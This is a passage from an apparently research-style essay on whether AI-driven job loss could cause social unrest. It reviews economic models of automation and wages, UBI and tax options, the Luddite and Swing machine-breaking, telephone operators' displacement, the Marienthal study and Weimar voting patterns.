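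In the model, each further job costs more to automate than the last. A firm acting alone keeps automating until the next job would cost $33,250. If the ten firms could decide together, they would stop at $17,500. Acting separately, they automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits, and both workers and owners end up poorer. More competition makes this worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. More productive AI also makes it worse because every firm automates to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out.

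Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the example, the right tax is $15,750 per automated job, which is the loss each one imposes on the firm's rivals. A tax on profits has no effect on layoffs, because the number of layoffs that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, doesn't help either. People get it whether or not they have a job, so a layoff destroys as much spending as before. Retraining, severance pay and giving workers shares in their firms reduce the excess but don't remove it unless displaced workers recover their whole income. An agreement between firms would collapse, because each would gain by breaking it.

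The result depends heavily on what owners do with the money they save. The basic model assumes they spend none of it in the same industry. In the example, the problem would disappear if they spent half of it there. The model also has no central bank to support demand when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not been large enough for the effect to show up in profits, and they present it as a vulnerability in the economy rather than a current crisis.

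I think the trap is a reason to doubt that firms will slow automation on their own, but it is much weaker evidence that they will automate to the point of ruin.

### Wages as AI approaches human level

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages when machines can do nearly everything. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Production requires every task, so early automation helps workers. People concentrate on the tasks machines can't yet do, and their work becomes more valuable because it helps complete more output.

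This stops when too few tasks are left. People then crowd into them, and eventually some have to compete directly with machines, at which point a worker earns only what a machine earns for the same work. If a fraction Φ of tasks is automated, and there are K units of capital and L workers, workers keep their advantage as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, they lose it when 91% of tasks are automated. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations with this much capital, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by roughly 85% once machines do more than about 83%. Workers who judged the danger by their pay would therefore be misled just before the fall.

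More capital per worker postpones the collapse, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. There are always some left, and wages keep rising as the economy grows at about 2% a year.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
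- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

The model's starting values imply that wages in the two AGI scenarios end up about 64% below where they started. They then stay flat while the economy grows at 18% a year. Everyone in the model still has a job, so the unemployment rate would not reflect the fall in wages. Whether people count as unemployable then depends on whether they can live on 36% of the starting wage.

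The bout of automation is the most relevant case for a claim about the run-up to a singularity, because it doesn't require machines ever to replace people completely. Several years of collapsed wages could be long enough for a revolt, even if the collapse looked like only a dip over thirty years.

### The case against lasting mass unemployment

Many economists expect people to keep working, and these models partly support their reasons. One reason is that wages can fall until employers want to hire again. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6%, but their wages are 42% lower than they would have been without AI. If wages hardly adjust, unemployment reaches 24%. In Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI replaces likewise move into worse-paid work instead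 of dropping out. This is a good argument against mass unemployment, but there could still be unrest, since a lawyer who becomes a badly paid waiter also has a grievance.

A more hopeful argument is that someone can always build more machines. If investment responds strongly enough to demand, competition drives the return on capital back to its normal level and workers get the gains. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30% higher than without AI if the supply of capital is perfectly flexible, but 9% lower if it responds weakly. Data centres take time to build, so the 9% fall may be a better guide to the first few years and the 30% rise a better guide to later decades.

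People may also keep some tasks that everything else depends on. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that if even a fraction of essential tasks needs a human, labour moves into those tasks, becomes scarce there and earns high pay. Inequality then rises for a while before falling back towards its earlier level. Society could create such tasks by insisting on human judges or priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

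The argument that new tasks will replace lost work is harder to assess. Korinek and Suh point out that a new job usually recombines old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, typing, reading the answer and judging it. If machines have all the basic abilities, they can do new jobs as soon as those jobs appear. Past automation never came close to covering all these abilities, so two centuries of new jobs are poor evidence about AI that can do everything people can do, though they are good evidence about AI that can do half of it.

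The main disagreement is about whether machines will be able to do every essential task, and how soon. Although Acemoglu has published one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic effects, he was among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter in July 2026 asking for guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

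### Enough money, and reasons it might not arrive

In the extreme scenario, the American economy in 2030 is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of national income, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore what cognitive workers had lost and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They know of no precedent for a transfer of that size in response to technological change. When Chinese imports destroyed jobs in some American regions, there was little compensation.

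Compensating workers could be harder if AI adds less to the economy. Korinek and colleagues describe a case where AI spreads as in the substantial scenario, but mostly replaces people and creates no new tasks, while the supply of capital grows slowly. The economy is then only 7% larger, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

In Jackson and Kanik's model of an AI industry controlled by a single company, profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces. A tax on those profits can't fully compensate these workers, so the government also has to tax the engineers and others whose pay AI has raised. Profits eventually grow large enough to cover the compensation, but that may be too late for the first people to lose their jobs.

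A UBI is the best-known way to make the transfer. Growiec and colleagues point out that paying everyone the same amount leaves the dollar gap between rich and poor as it was, so the effect on inequality depends on who funds it. Most of the obvious sources have a weakness:

- **Wages** are a shrinking tax base if automation reduces labour's share of income.
- **Capital**, including computers and robots, is where the income goes under full automation. But owners can move it abroad, so the tax probably needs international agreement.
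- **AI use** could be taxed through a "token tax", a charge on the text and other output that models process. It might reduce inequality at first. Later, AI software becomes abundant and cheap, and most of the income goes to the owners of the hardware it runs on.
- **Consumption** is a steadier base during the transition and doesn't discourage investment, but the tax falls hardest on the poor unless the government designs it carefully.
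- **Land** can't leave the country. However, natural resources earn less than 5% of national income.

Growiec and colleagues prefer either a UBI funded by taxes on capital or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. People couldn't sell these shares, and their income from them would rise automatically with the return on capital.

A UBI has no such automatic link. If it started at 10% of national income and grew by 2% a year while the economy grew by 15%, it would be worth only 3% of national income after ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for this kind of slow growth. No politician would have to abolish the payment. Recipients would still get a little more each year but would fall further behind, which Ted Gurr's theory of relative deprivation suggests would make them angry.

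### Models with no politics in them

Almost all of these models can show that compensation is possible, but not whether a government would pay it. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, it collects its income as profit instead, so the model leaves no room for conflict between workers and owners. Korinek and colleagues list political economy among the forces they leave out. Growiec and colleagues compare the effects taxes would have once in place, and mention lobbying only in passing.

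One exception is Stiefenhofer's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, which adds redistribution and bargaining to a model in which AI can drive wages and employment to zero. Writers on AI risk often assert the connection between unemployment and unrest that the economists omit, but don't explain it. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for instance, lists social unrest and political upheaval as possible results of mass unemployment, alongside cyberattacks and surveillance. Acemoglu and Robinson's models of revolution do explain when the poor would revolt, but they take the division of income as given.

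Models that leave out politics also leave out its effects on automation. Korinek and Suh's equations suggest that these effects would depend on what protesters did. Once automation has begun to push wages down, rules that slow the automation of further tasks raise wages but reduce output. Destroying machines lowers wages as long as workers still have their advantage over machines, because it reduces the amount of capital. If rioters destroyed enough capital, they would cause the wage collapse they feared.

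## Machine-breaking and other historical responses to automation

English workers broke machines for more than 150 years. In 1675, London silk weavers spent four days smashing and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. The two largest waves were the Luddite campaign of 1811 to 1816 and the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, and the practice mostly died out in the 1830s. These two waves are the best-documented violent reactions to labour-saving machines, although both groups were also angry about much else.

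### The Luddites

The campaign began among stocking-makers in the villages around Nottingham, many of whom rented their knitting frames from merchants called hosiers. They objected to low piece rates, payment in goods instead of cash, the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship, and the use of large frames to make shoddy stockings called "cut-ups". They did not object to the knitting frame itself, which had been invented about two centuries earlier.

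In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Griffin describes how the Luddites began fairly gently. In February 1811, knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, removed wires that the frames needed, and left them in local churches to be held until the hosiers agreed to better terms. The hosiers didn't agree, and on the night of 11 March the knitters destroyed about 60 frames. Their imaginary commander, General Ludd, was named after a Ned Lud who had supposedly smashed frames in Leicester in 1779. In November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. The defenders shot one attacker dead, but the others got in and destroyed every wide frame, leaving the standard ones alone.

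The Luddites of the Midlands broke roughly 1,000 of 25,000 frames in about a year, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005). By then the campaign had spread north, where new machines were a more direct threat. Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that could do their job. In Lancashire, crowds attacked steam-powered looms during riots over food prices. Mill owners and soldiers fought back, killing two men at Rawfolds in Yorkshire and five at Middleton in Lancashire. The croppers then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, and began raiding houses for guns.

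The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In February 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years in an Australian penal colony to death. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Smaller outbreaks continued until early 1817.

Textile workers had tried legal methods first. In 1809 Parliament repealed a law against hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades. It ignored the mass petitions that followed, one of which supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures.

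### The Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. In winter, farm labourers earned up to half of their income by threshing by hand, beating the grain with a hinged stick called a flail. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. The first machine dates from 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought few until after 1810.

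On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine in the Elham Valley in Kent. They had warned local farmers to stop using the machines, and they spared those who obeyed. When the first of these men came to trial, the magistrates could have transported them for seven years but jailed them for only four days, partly for fear of reprisals. Labourers elsewhere took this as approval and began breaking machines too. In terms of Granovetter's model of riots, in which each person joins once enough others have, the lenient sentence lowered many people's thresholds at once.

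Eventually there were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Many farmers got threatening letters signed "Swing", the name of another imaginary captain. The rioters wanted an end to the machines, higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes (payments to the church). Some asked farmers to pay them for breaking the machines.

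Some property owners also sympathized with the machine-breakers. At Hindon in Wiltshire, farmers put their threshing machines outside for the crowd to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, reminded them that machines deserved the same legal protection as other property.

The government again used troops and set up special courts. Judges passed more than 200 death sentences but spared most of the condemned. The courts executed 19 people, transported 505 and imprisoned 644. Horn counts only two people killed by the Luddites and the Swing rioters combined.

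### Whether the rioters were mistaken

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". Stocking-makers worked in scattered cottages, had no strike funds and could expect hungry neighbours to take their places, so it was very hard to keep a strike going. Breaking the frames kept replacements from doing the strikers' work and made the hosiers who rented them out lose money. For a long time, many historians had instead seen the Luddites much as the word is used now, as people who foolishly resisted new technology.

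In the 1740s, miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery during a dispute and won a sizeable pay rise. The machinery was the most expensive thing their employers owned, not a replacement for the miners' labour.

Workers also did not attack every machine that threatened their jobs. Between 1778 and 1780, crowds in Lancashire destroyed large spinning jennies, which were suitable only for factories, but spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer.

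The workers also had some support from economic theory. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but he changed his mind in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo's argument depends on what happens while the machine is being built. Suppose an employer has 100 workers, who produce enough food and clothing each year to support 100 workers for the next year, plus a profit. The employer moves 50 of them to building a machine. The remaining workers make only half as much food and clothing that year, which leaves enough to support fewer than 50 workers the year after. The employer loses nothing, because the machine is worth as much as the missing goods, but more than half of the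 workers lose their jobs. Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought investors would take their money to countries that allowed it.

Other economists thought Ricardo had found a rare exception. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted only two cases in which machinery could lower wages in general: Ricardo's, and that of a machine that uses up more of the goods workers live on than it produces. McCulloch, also in 1830, accepted that machines sometimes force people to change jobs but thought that they usually increase the demand for labour. He was largely right over the following century, but long-run demand was little help to labourers who needed wages in the winter of 1830.

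The Swing rioters seem to have been partly right to blame threshing machines for their problems. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, while summer unemployment was no different. But there had also been a poor harvest, and landowners had earlier fenced off the commons where labourers used to graze their animals.

Anyone who joined the riots risked exile to Australia for a pay rise that neighbours who stayed at home would get too. Labourers soon lost most of the pay rises, but in many districts they kept the machines away for about ten years. These gains were small compared with the 19 executions and 505 transportations, but rioting wasn't obviously irrational for people who had already asked without success.

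### Evidence that the machines caused the riots

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used data on 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to test whether threshing machines and riots occurred in the same places by coincidence. There was no national list of threshing machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for advertisements that mentioned one. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Most of the advertisements offered a farm for sale or rent, or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines recorded in official surveys of farming, and took their data on riots from court records and newspapers.

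Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and about 13.6% of parishes without one. After adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other factors, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

These figures could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or harsh landlords may have both bought machines and provoked riots for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used clay soil as an "instrument", something that affects how many machines a parish has but has no other connection with riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils, so parishes with a lot of clay had fewer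 machines for reasons unrelated to local politics.

Compared with a similar parish that had no heavy soil, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affects riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

With further adjustments for region, the estimate is 6.6.

The figure of 6.4 riots per recorded machine probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes (11%) had published an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large.

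The assumption about soil looks reasonable. Parishes with heavy soil were similar to others in population density, spending on poor relief and occupations. They had also been about as peaceful before 1830, so wheat-growing areas weren't simply more rebellious. Wheat areas could still have differed in some way that mattered only in 1830, for example if that year's unusually wet weather hurt them more.

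The effect of the machines also varied by place. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing towns. In the closer half, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half, presumably because labourers could leave for jobs in the towns. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers with nothing but their wages. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the data.

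Even so, about three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot, so the presence of a machine in 1830 was a poor basis for predicting one.

### Effects on Parliament

Most of the Swing riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. Only about 344,000 people could vote, and farm labourers generally could not. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the 1831 results. They found that voters who had experienced the violence nearby became more likely to support politicians who wanted to reform Parliament. The reformers won the election, and the Great Reform Act followed in 1832.

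The 1832 Reform Act only partly fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a frightened elite gives the vote to the people who might revolt. The Act extended the vote mainly to the middle class. Labourers still couldn't vote, and two years later the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

A second study by the same economists, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), suggests the riots mattered less. It examines how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill on 22 March 1831, when it survived by a single vote. Violence in towns had some influence on their votes but violence in the countryside had none, while peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part. The two studies are compatible because the members who voted in March had won their seats before most of the riots. The riots may have changed who got elected later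 without changing the minds of sitting members.

### Whether machine-breaking delayed mechanisation

The Swing rioters had the clearest success. Griffin finds that threshing machines didn't return to general use in many districts until the start of the 1840s. Woollen workers in the west of England were also fairly successful. Their attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 kept most cloth-finishing machines out of the area until after 1815, and earlier protests in Somerset kept spinning jennies from spreading there until the late 1780s. Horn adds that an attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have delayed mechanised spinning for a generation.

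Employers' own doubts may explain some of these delays. Many farmers weren't sure that threshing machines were worth having, and the radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery against the Luddites in 1816, argued in 1831 that the machines were unprofitable. When a machine is barely profitable, a small risk of arson can make it not worth using. Suppose a machine saves a farmer £20 a year, and his barn and crops are worth £500. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone will burn them because of the machine, the expected loss is £25, and the farmer would do better to go back to hiring men with flails. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to determine how much of the delay came from the rioters and how much from reluctant employers.

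The abstract of a 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* makes the stronger claim that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas affected by Swing. The article published in 2020 doesn't repeat this claim, so it is best treated with caution.

Keeping a machine out of one county also did little to stop its use in another. While workers in the west of England resisted machines, the woollen industry moved increasingly to Yorkshire, where manufacturers used them. The western workers delayed mechanisation in their region but couldn't make customers keep buying their cloth.

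Machine-breaking may have had more effect in France than in England. It was less common in France until 1789, when several outbreaks coincided with the start of the Revolution. Around Rouen, the centre of the French cotton industry, crowds destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies between July and October. In Troyes, a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, after posters accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though this would put at least 800 people out of work. Manufacturers there dropped plans to buy English-style machines and turned to linen and expensive hand-woven cotton.

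Horn argues that the main difference was the government. English manufacturers could rely on soldiers and judges to protect them, whereas French manufacturers faced crowds that had just helped to overthrow the old order. He compares two inventors. James Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, which was notorious for frame-breaking, after rioters in Lancashire destroyed his spinning jennies. Jacques Sauvade eventually moved his fork-making business to a town in eastern France where workers would accept the machines, after a crowd burned his metal workshop in Saint-Étienne in 1789. Fork-making did well in the new town and died out in Saint-Étienne.

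This account is plausible, but it rests on a few towns and people. Nottinghamshire's stocking trade needed a lot of yarn, which gave Hargreaves a good reason to go there whatever he thought about rioters. French industry also faced English competition and more than twenty years of war, and it's hard to say how far it would have fallen behind without the machine-breakers.

### Automation that met little resistance

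Hobsbawm thought resistance to labour-saving machines was "surprisingly weak in practice". Printers, for example, caused little trouble over the power presses that arrived after 1815. He argued that employers tended to buy machines in good years, when workers could easily find other jobs. By the time a slump came, new workers were already running the machines and the workers they replaced had lost their bargaining power.

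Telephone operators in the United States are a well-measured example from the following century. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 they made up about 2% of all working women, and about 4% of the nearly 3 million young, white, American-born women who worked. Then AT&T began replacing them, city by city, with mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that when a city changed over, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

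In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual women from one census to the next, even if they had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, women who had been operators in the automated cities were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women, who would have become operators if the jobs had still existed, were as likely to work as before, mostly as secretaries, typists or food service workers. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that people at the time were wrong to fear that young women's opportunities were gone for good.

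High turnover must have lessened the harm to operators. Up to 40% of them left each year, and a changeover took two or three years to prepare. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff two years in advance could have reduced its workforce by 64% without dismissing anyone (1 − 0.6²), or by 78% with three years' notice. Some women lost careers they wanted to keep. But most operators in 1920 probably didn't expect to be doing the job ten years later, so by Gurr's theory of relative deprivation they had less to be angry about than a cropper who had spent years learning his trade.

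Handloom weaving in Britain declined much more slowly. In 1792 weavers in Manchester burned down a factory that held 24 power looms. In 1826, during a slump, crowds in Lancashire smashed about 1,000 power looms in three days. Yet the cotton industry still had something like 200,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s, and only a few tens of thousands by 1850. The fastest losses therefore came after the largest riots, and they did not provoke loom-breaking on the scale of 1826. Many weavers instead supported Chartism, a mass movement for the right to vote.

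The weavers' case suggests that a slow decline doesn't entirely prevent unrest. Over the decades it lasts, a bad year might set off a riot, but young people also have time to choose another trade, so fewer people are left to riot each time.

### What differed between the cases

Caprettini and Voth attribute the violence of 1830 partly to how quickly labourers lost their winter work, and they contrast this with the more gradual disappearance of telephone operators. But the difference in speed isn't so clear. Threshing machines had been spreading for twenty years when the riots began, and the first one in part of West Sussex was nearly forty years old. AT&T took until 1978 to automate its whole network, but the changeover in a typical small city took a few minutes.

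The state of the economy seems to explain the timing of riots better than the arrival of machines does. The main waves of machine-breaking came in the slumps of 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, often long after the machines had been introduced. If displaced workers today behave the same way, calm during a boom is weak evidence that they have accepted AI. The greatest risk of unrest may come in the first deep recession after companies have adopted it.

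Workers' responses also depend on how concentrated the losses are. Farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and those in a village all lost the same work in the same months. They drank together and could walk to the next parish to recruit more people. Telephone operators shared an employer, which could have made them easier to organise, but AT&T automated the exchanges in different cities years apart, so the operators never all faced the loss at once.

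The availability of other work is the factor with the best evidence. The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing towns, where workers could find other jobs, and new office jobs absorbed the young women who would have become telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross find that this adjustment worked less well in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when fewer suitable jobs were open. The comparison with AI could fail here, because a thresher could move to Manchester for work, but moving would not help people whom AI had made unemployable.

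The evidence on poor relief is much thinner. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, and that unrest is much more likely without them. This may well be true, but he and Caprettini didn't have enough data in their study to test whether discontent with poor relief caused the riots. England had one of the earliest welfare systems, and the riots happened anyway. But some historians think that early increases in wages and relief kept north-west Wiltshire calmer than its neighbours.

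The vote probably does more to prevent unrest when the people who use it sometimes win. In 1778, Nottingham's stocking-makers were organised well enough to help elect a sympathetic member of Parliament. When Parliament rejected a bill to regulate their wages, they wrecked the houses of a manufacturer who had testified against them and destroyed about 300 of his frames. The vote alone may therefore not explain the calm of the 1920s, although American women had gained it nationally in 1920 and English labourers had lacked it.

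There are too few cases to separate these influences reliably. The operators differed from the threshers in their prospects, political rights, age, sex and many other ways, any of which could explain why the two groups responded differently.

### What the records leave out

Riots leave court records, newspaper reports and bills for damage, while a labourer who grumbles about a machine and then finds other work leaves almost no record. Historians therefore know much more about cases where workers fought automation than about cases where they gave in, and anyone who judges from famous cases will overestimate how often machines lead to revolt. Caprettini and Voth avoid this mistake within England in 1830 because they count peaceful parishes as well as violent ones, but they chose to study threshing machines because of the riots. Estimating how often automation causes unrest would require a list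 of labour-saving machines compiled without knowing how workers had reacted to each, and no such list exists.

Gaps in the records can also hide resistance. Griffin points out that threats and grumbling seldom reached the archives, and that newspapers were more likely to report an attack near a large town. He gives the example of a Wimbledon farmer who bought a threshing machine in 1791 and offered to thresh his neighbours' grain as well. Local labourers threatened to burn the machine. An agricultural journal reported that people expected this to happen, but no record shows whether the machine was burned.

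## Studies of unemployment, violence and voting since 1919

Historians know little about workers who lost their jobs and made no trouble. Social scientists began to fill this gap in the 1930s by studying unemployed people whether or not they rioted. Later studies compared unemployment, violence and votes across whole countries. Many of the people in these studies lost their work to recessions or foreign competition, so the results are better evidence about job loss in general than about how people react when a machine replaces them.

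### Resignation in Marienthal

Marienthal was a textile village near Vienna whose factory closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Its workers had a history of militancy. It took soldiers to end their strike in 1890, and the whole workforce joined a national textile strike in 1925. Austrian socialists were arguing about whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary, and Otto Bauer, the leader of the Social Democrats, suggested that researchers study the village to find out. (Austria has since tried out a job guarantee in the same place.)

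*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933, describes what a team of psychologists found in the village of that name between December 1931 and May 1932. The team kept a file on each of the village's 478 families. They also collected 62 life histories, time sheets from 80 people, a week of meal records from 40 families, and the accounts of the library, the clubs and the co-operative shop. Team members were expected to do more than observe, so they handed out clothes, held free medical clinics and taught dressmaking while taking notes. They also hid with a stopwatch and timed people crossing the main street. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. The women had lost their wages but still had households to run. Oeser, a psychologist who summarised the study in 1939, reported that 88 of 100 men carried no watch.

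Most families lived on relief payments worth about a quarter of normal wages. Their political activity fell, even though they had plenty of time for politics and apparently good reason to be angry.

| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–1931 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper | 1927–1930 | −60% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–1931 | −33% |
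| Members of the German nationalist athletics club | 1927–1931 | −52% |
| Members of the socialist cremation society | 1927–1931 | +19% |

Saving money was only part of people's motive. The library had abolished its borrowing fee and bought more books, the newspaper had a cheap rate for the unemployed, and the political groups had cut their fees to almost nothing. The cremation society was an exception because it saved families from a funeral bill they couldn't afford.

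Votes hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80% in 1929 and 79% in 1932, while the combined share of the Communists and other small parties went from 3% to 6%. Fist fights had once been common after party meetings, but the worst incident of the 1932 campaign was the destruction of a few posters. Only seven of the 37 members of the young socialists' group were unemployed. The villagers turned some of their anger on their neighbours instead. Anonymous accusations that someone was working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the 28 were false.

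Jahoda and colleagues sorted families by how they ran their homes and how they thought about the future. "Unbroken" families looked after their homes and children, made plans and kept looking for work. "Resigned" families also looked after their homes and children but had stopped planning or hoping, and were often fairly content. "Broken" families were either in despair, with tidy homes but no hope, or so apathetic that they neglected even their children. The team classified 100 needy families in detail and then estimated that 23% of the whole village was unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% broken.

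One man in despair had been sure that someone of his ability could not fail. In his first year out of work he wrote 130 job applications and got no replies. By the time the team met him, he was spending half of each day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. He hoped that everything would collapse, but he did nothing to bring it about. Ted Gurr's theory of relative deprivation correctly predicts that such a man would suffer more than neighbours who had expected less. It doesn't explain why he did nothing, unless he also thought that political action was useless.

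The study also fits poorly with the theory that people revolt when they have organisations to join. Marienthal had a party, clubs and experienced strike leaders, but members drifted away. Unemployment seems to have weakened the organisations that could have led a protest. There was also nobody obvious to protest against, because the factory's owner had no production left to disrupt and workmen were already demolishing the buildings.

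Part of the resignation may have come from poverty rather than lack of work. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult (counting a child as a fraction of an adult), and broken families had 19 to 25. People on a generous basic income might therefore stay more active than these villagers, for good or ill. Some of the most energetic villagers had also left before the team arrived. Of the 60 who had emigrated, 47 were under forty.

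The timing could matter too, because the team arrived about two years after the closures began. If people get used to a lower income within a few years, as in Ova's model, an angrier period could already have passed. However, the villagers spent much of that time hoping the closure would end, and they heard repeated rumours that a Czech industrialist would restart the looms. They may have stayed calm at first because they had hope, and later because they expected less.

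Paul Lazarsfeld admitted in 1971 that the team had probably never had good sampling methods and had made up its categories by intuition. Marienthal was also unusual, which is a harder problem. Jahoda and colleagues called the community totally unemployed, although the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study* reports that unemployment affected about half of the workers and three-quarters of the families. Either way, it affected most people there. The team couldn't tell whether an unemployed person would react the same way in a city where others still had jobs, and they noted that the calm in the village was the opposite of what was happening in Germany.

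### Who voted for Hitler

Lazarsfeld thought the Nazis owed part of their early success to taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. This may help explain who fought in the streets, but unemployed people seem to have voted differently.

The Nazi party's share of eligible voters rose from less than 3% in December 1924 to 31.1% in July 1932, while Germany's national product fell by more than a quarter. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) found that the unemployed, and manual workers at high risk of unemployment, disproportionately supported the Communists and, to a lesser extent, the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among what the paper calls the "working poor". These were self-employed shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers, together with domestic workers and people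 who helped in a family business. The Depression made them poorer but was unlikely to put them out of work.

These choices matched the voters' interests. Shopkeepers had no use for unemployment insurance and could lose their shops if the Communists took power, whereas the Nazis promised to protect private property and revive business. In Catholic areas, many domestic and farm workers stayed loyal to the Centre Party, which had the church's support and provided local welfare.

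Because the ballot was secret, King and colleagues had to infer how each group voted from the totals for each area. This method, called ecological inference, is less reliable than asking people. Suppose 20% of a district's voters were unemployed and 30% of all its voters chose the Nazis. If none of the unemployed voted Nazi, 37.5% of the others must have. If all of the unemployed did, only 12.5% of the others did. The district's totals would be the same in both cases.

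A second district helps. If 40% of voters there are unemployed and the Nazis get 25% of the vote, both districts' results fit a Nazi vote of 10% among the unemployed and 35% among everyone else. But this assumes that each group votes the same way in both districts, and people with jobs may vote differently when many of their neighbours are out of work. King and colleagues use more sophisticated methods on many more districts, but acknowledge considerable uncertainty.

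They also stress that almost every group swung towards the Nazis, so the groups differed only in how far they moved. The local economy also mattered. In towns whose firms depended on Danatbank, a large bank that failed in 1931, incomes fell further than elsewhere and the Nazis gained up to 2.5 percentage points more.

If the inference is right, the most dangerous voters of the period were people who still worked but earned much less. Automation could produce many more such voters. In Korinek and Suh's models of the approach to AGI, everyone keeps a job while wages collapse. A freelance translator whose fees have fallen by 80% is in much the same position as a German shopkeeper in 1932, and wouldn't appear in the unemployment figures.

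The Weimar vote also shows that rational voting can end in catastrophe. On this account, people voted for the party that seemed to offer them the most, as voters do in ordinary elections.

### Budget cuts and unrest

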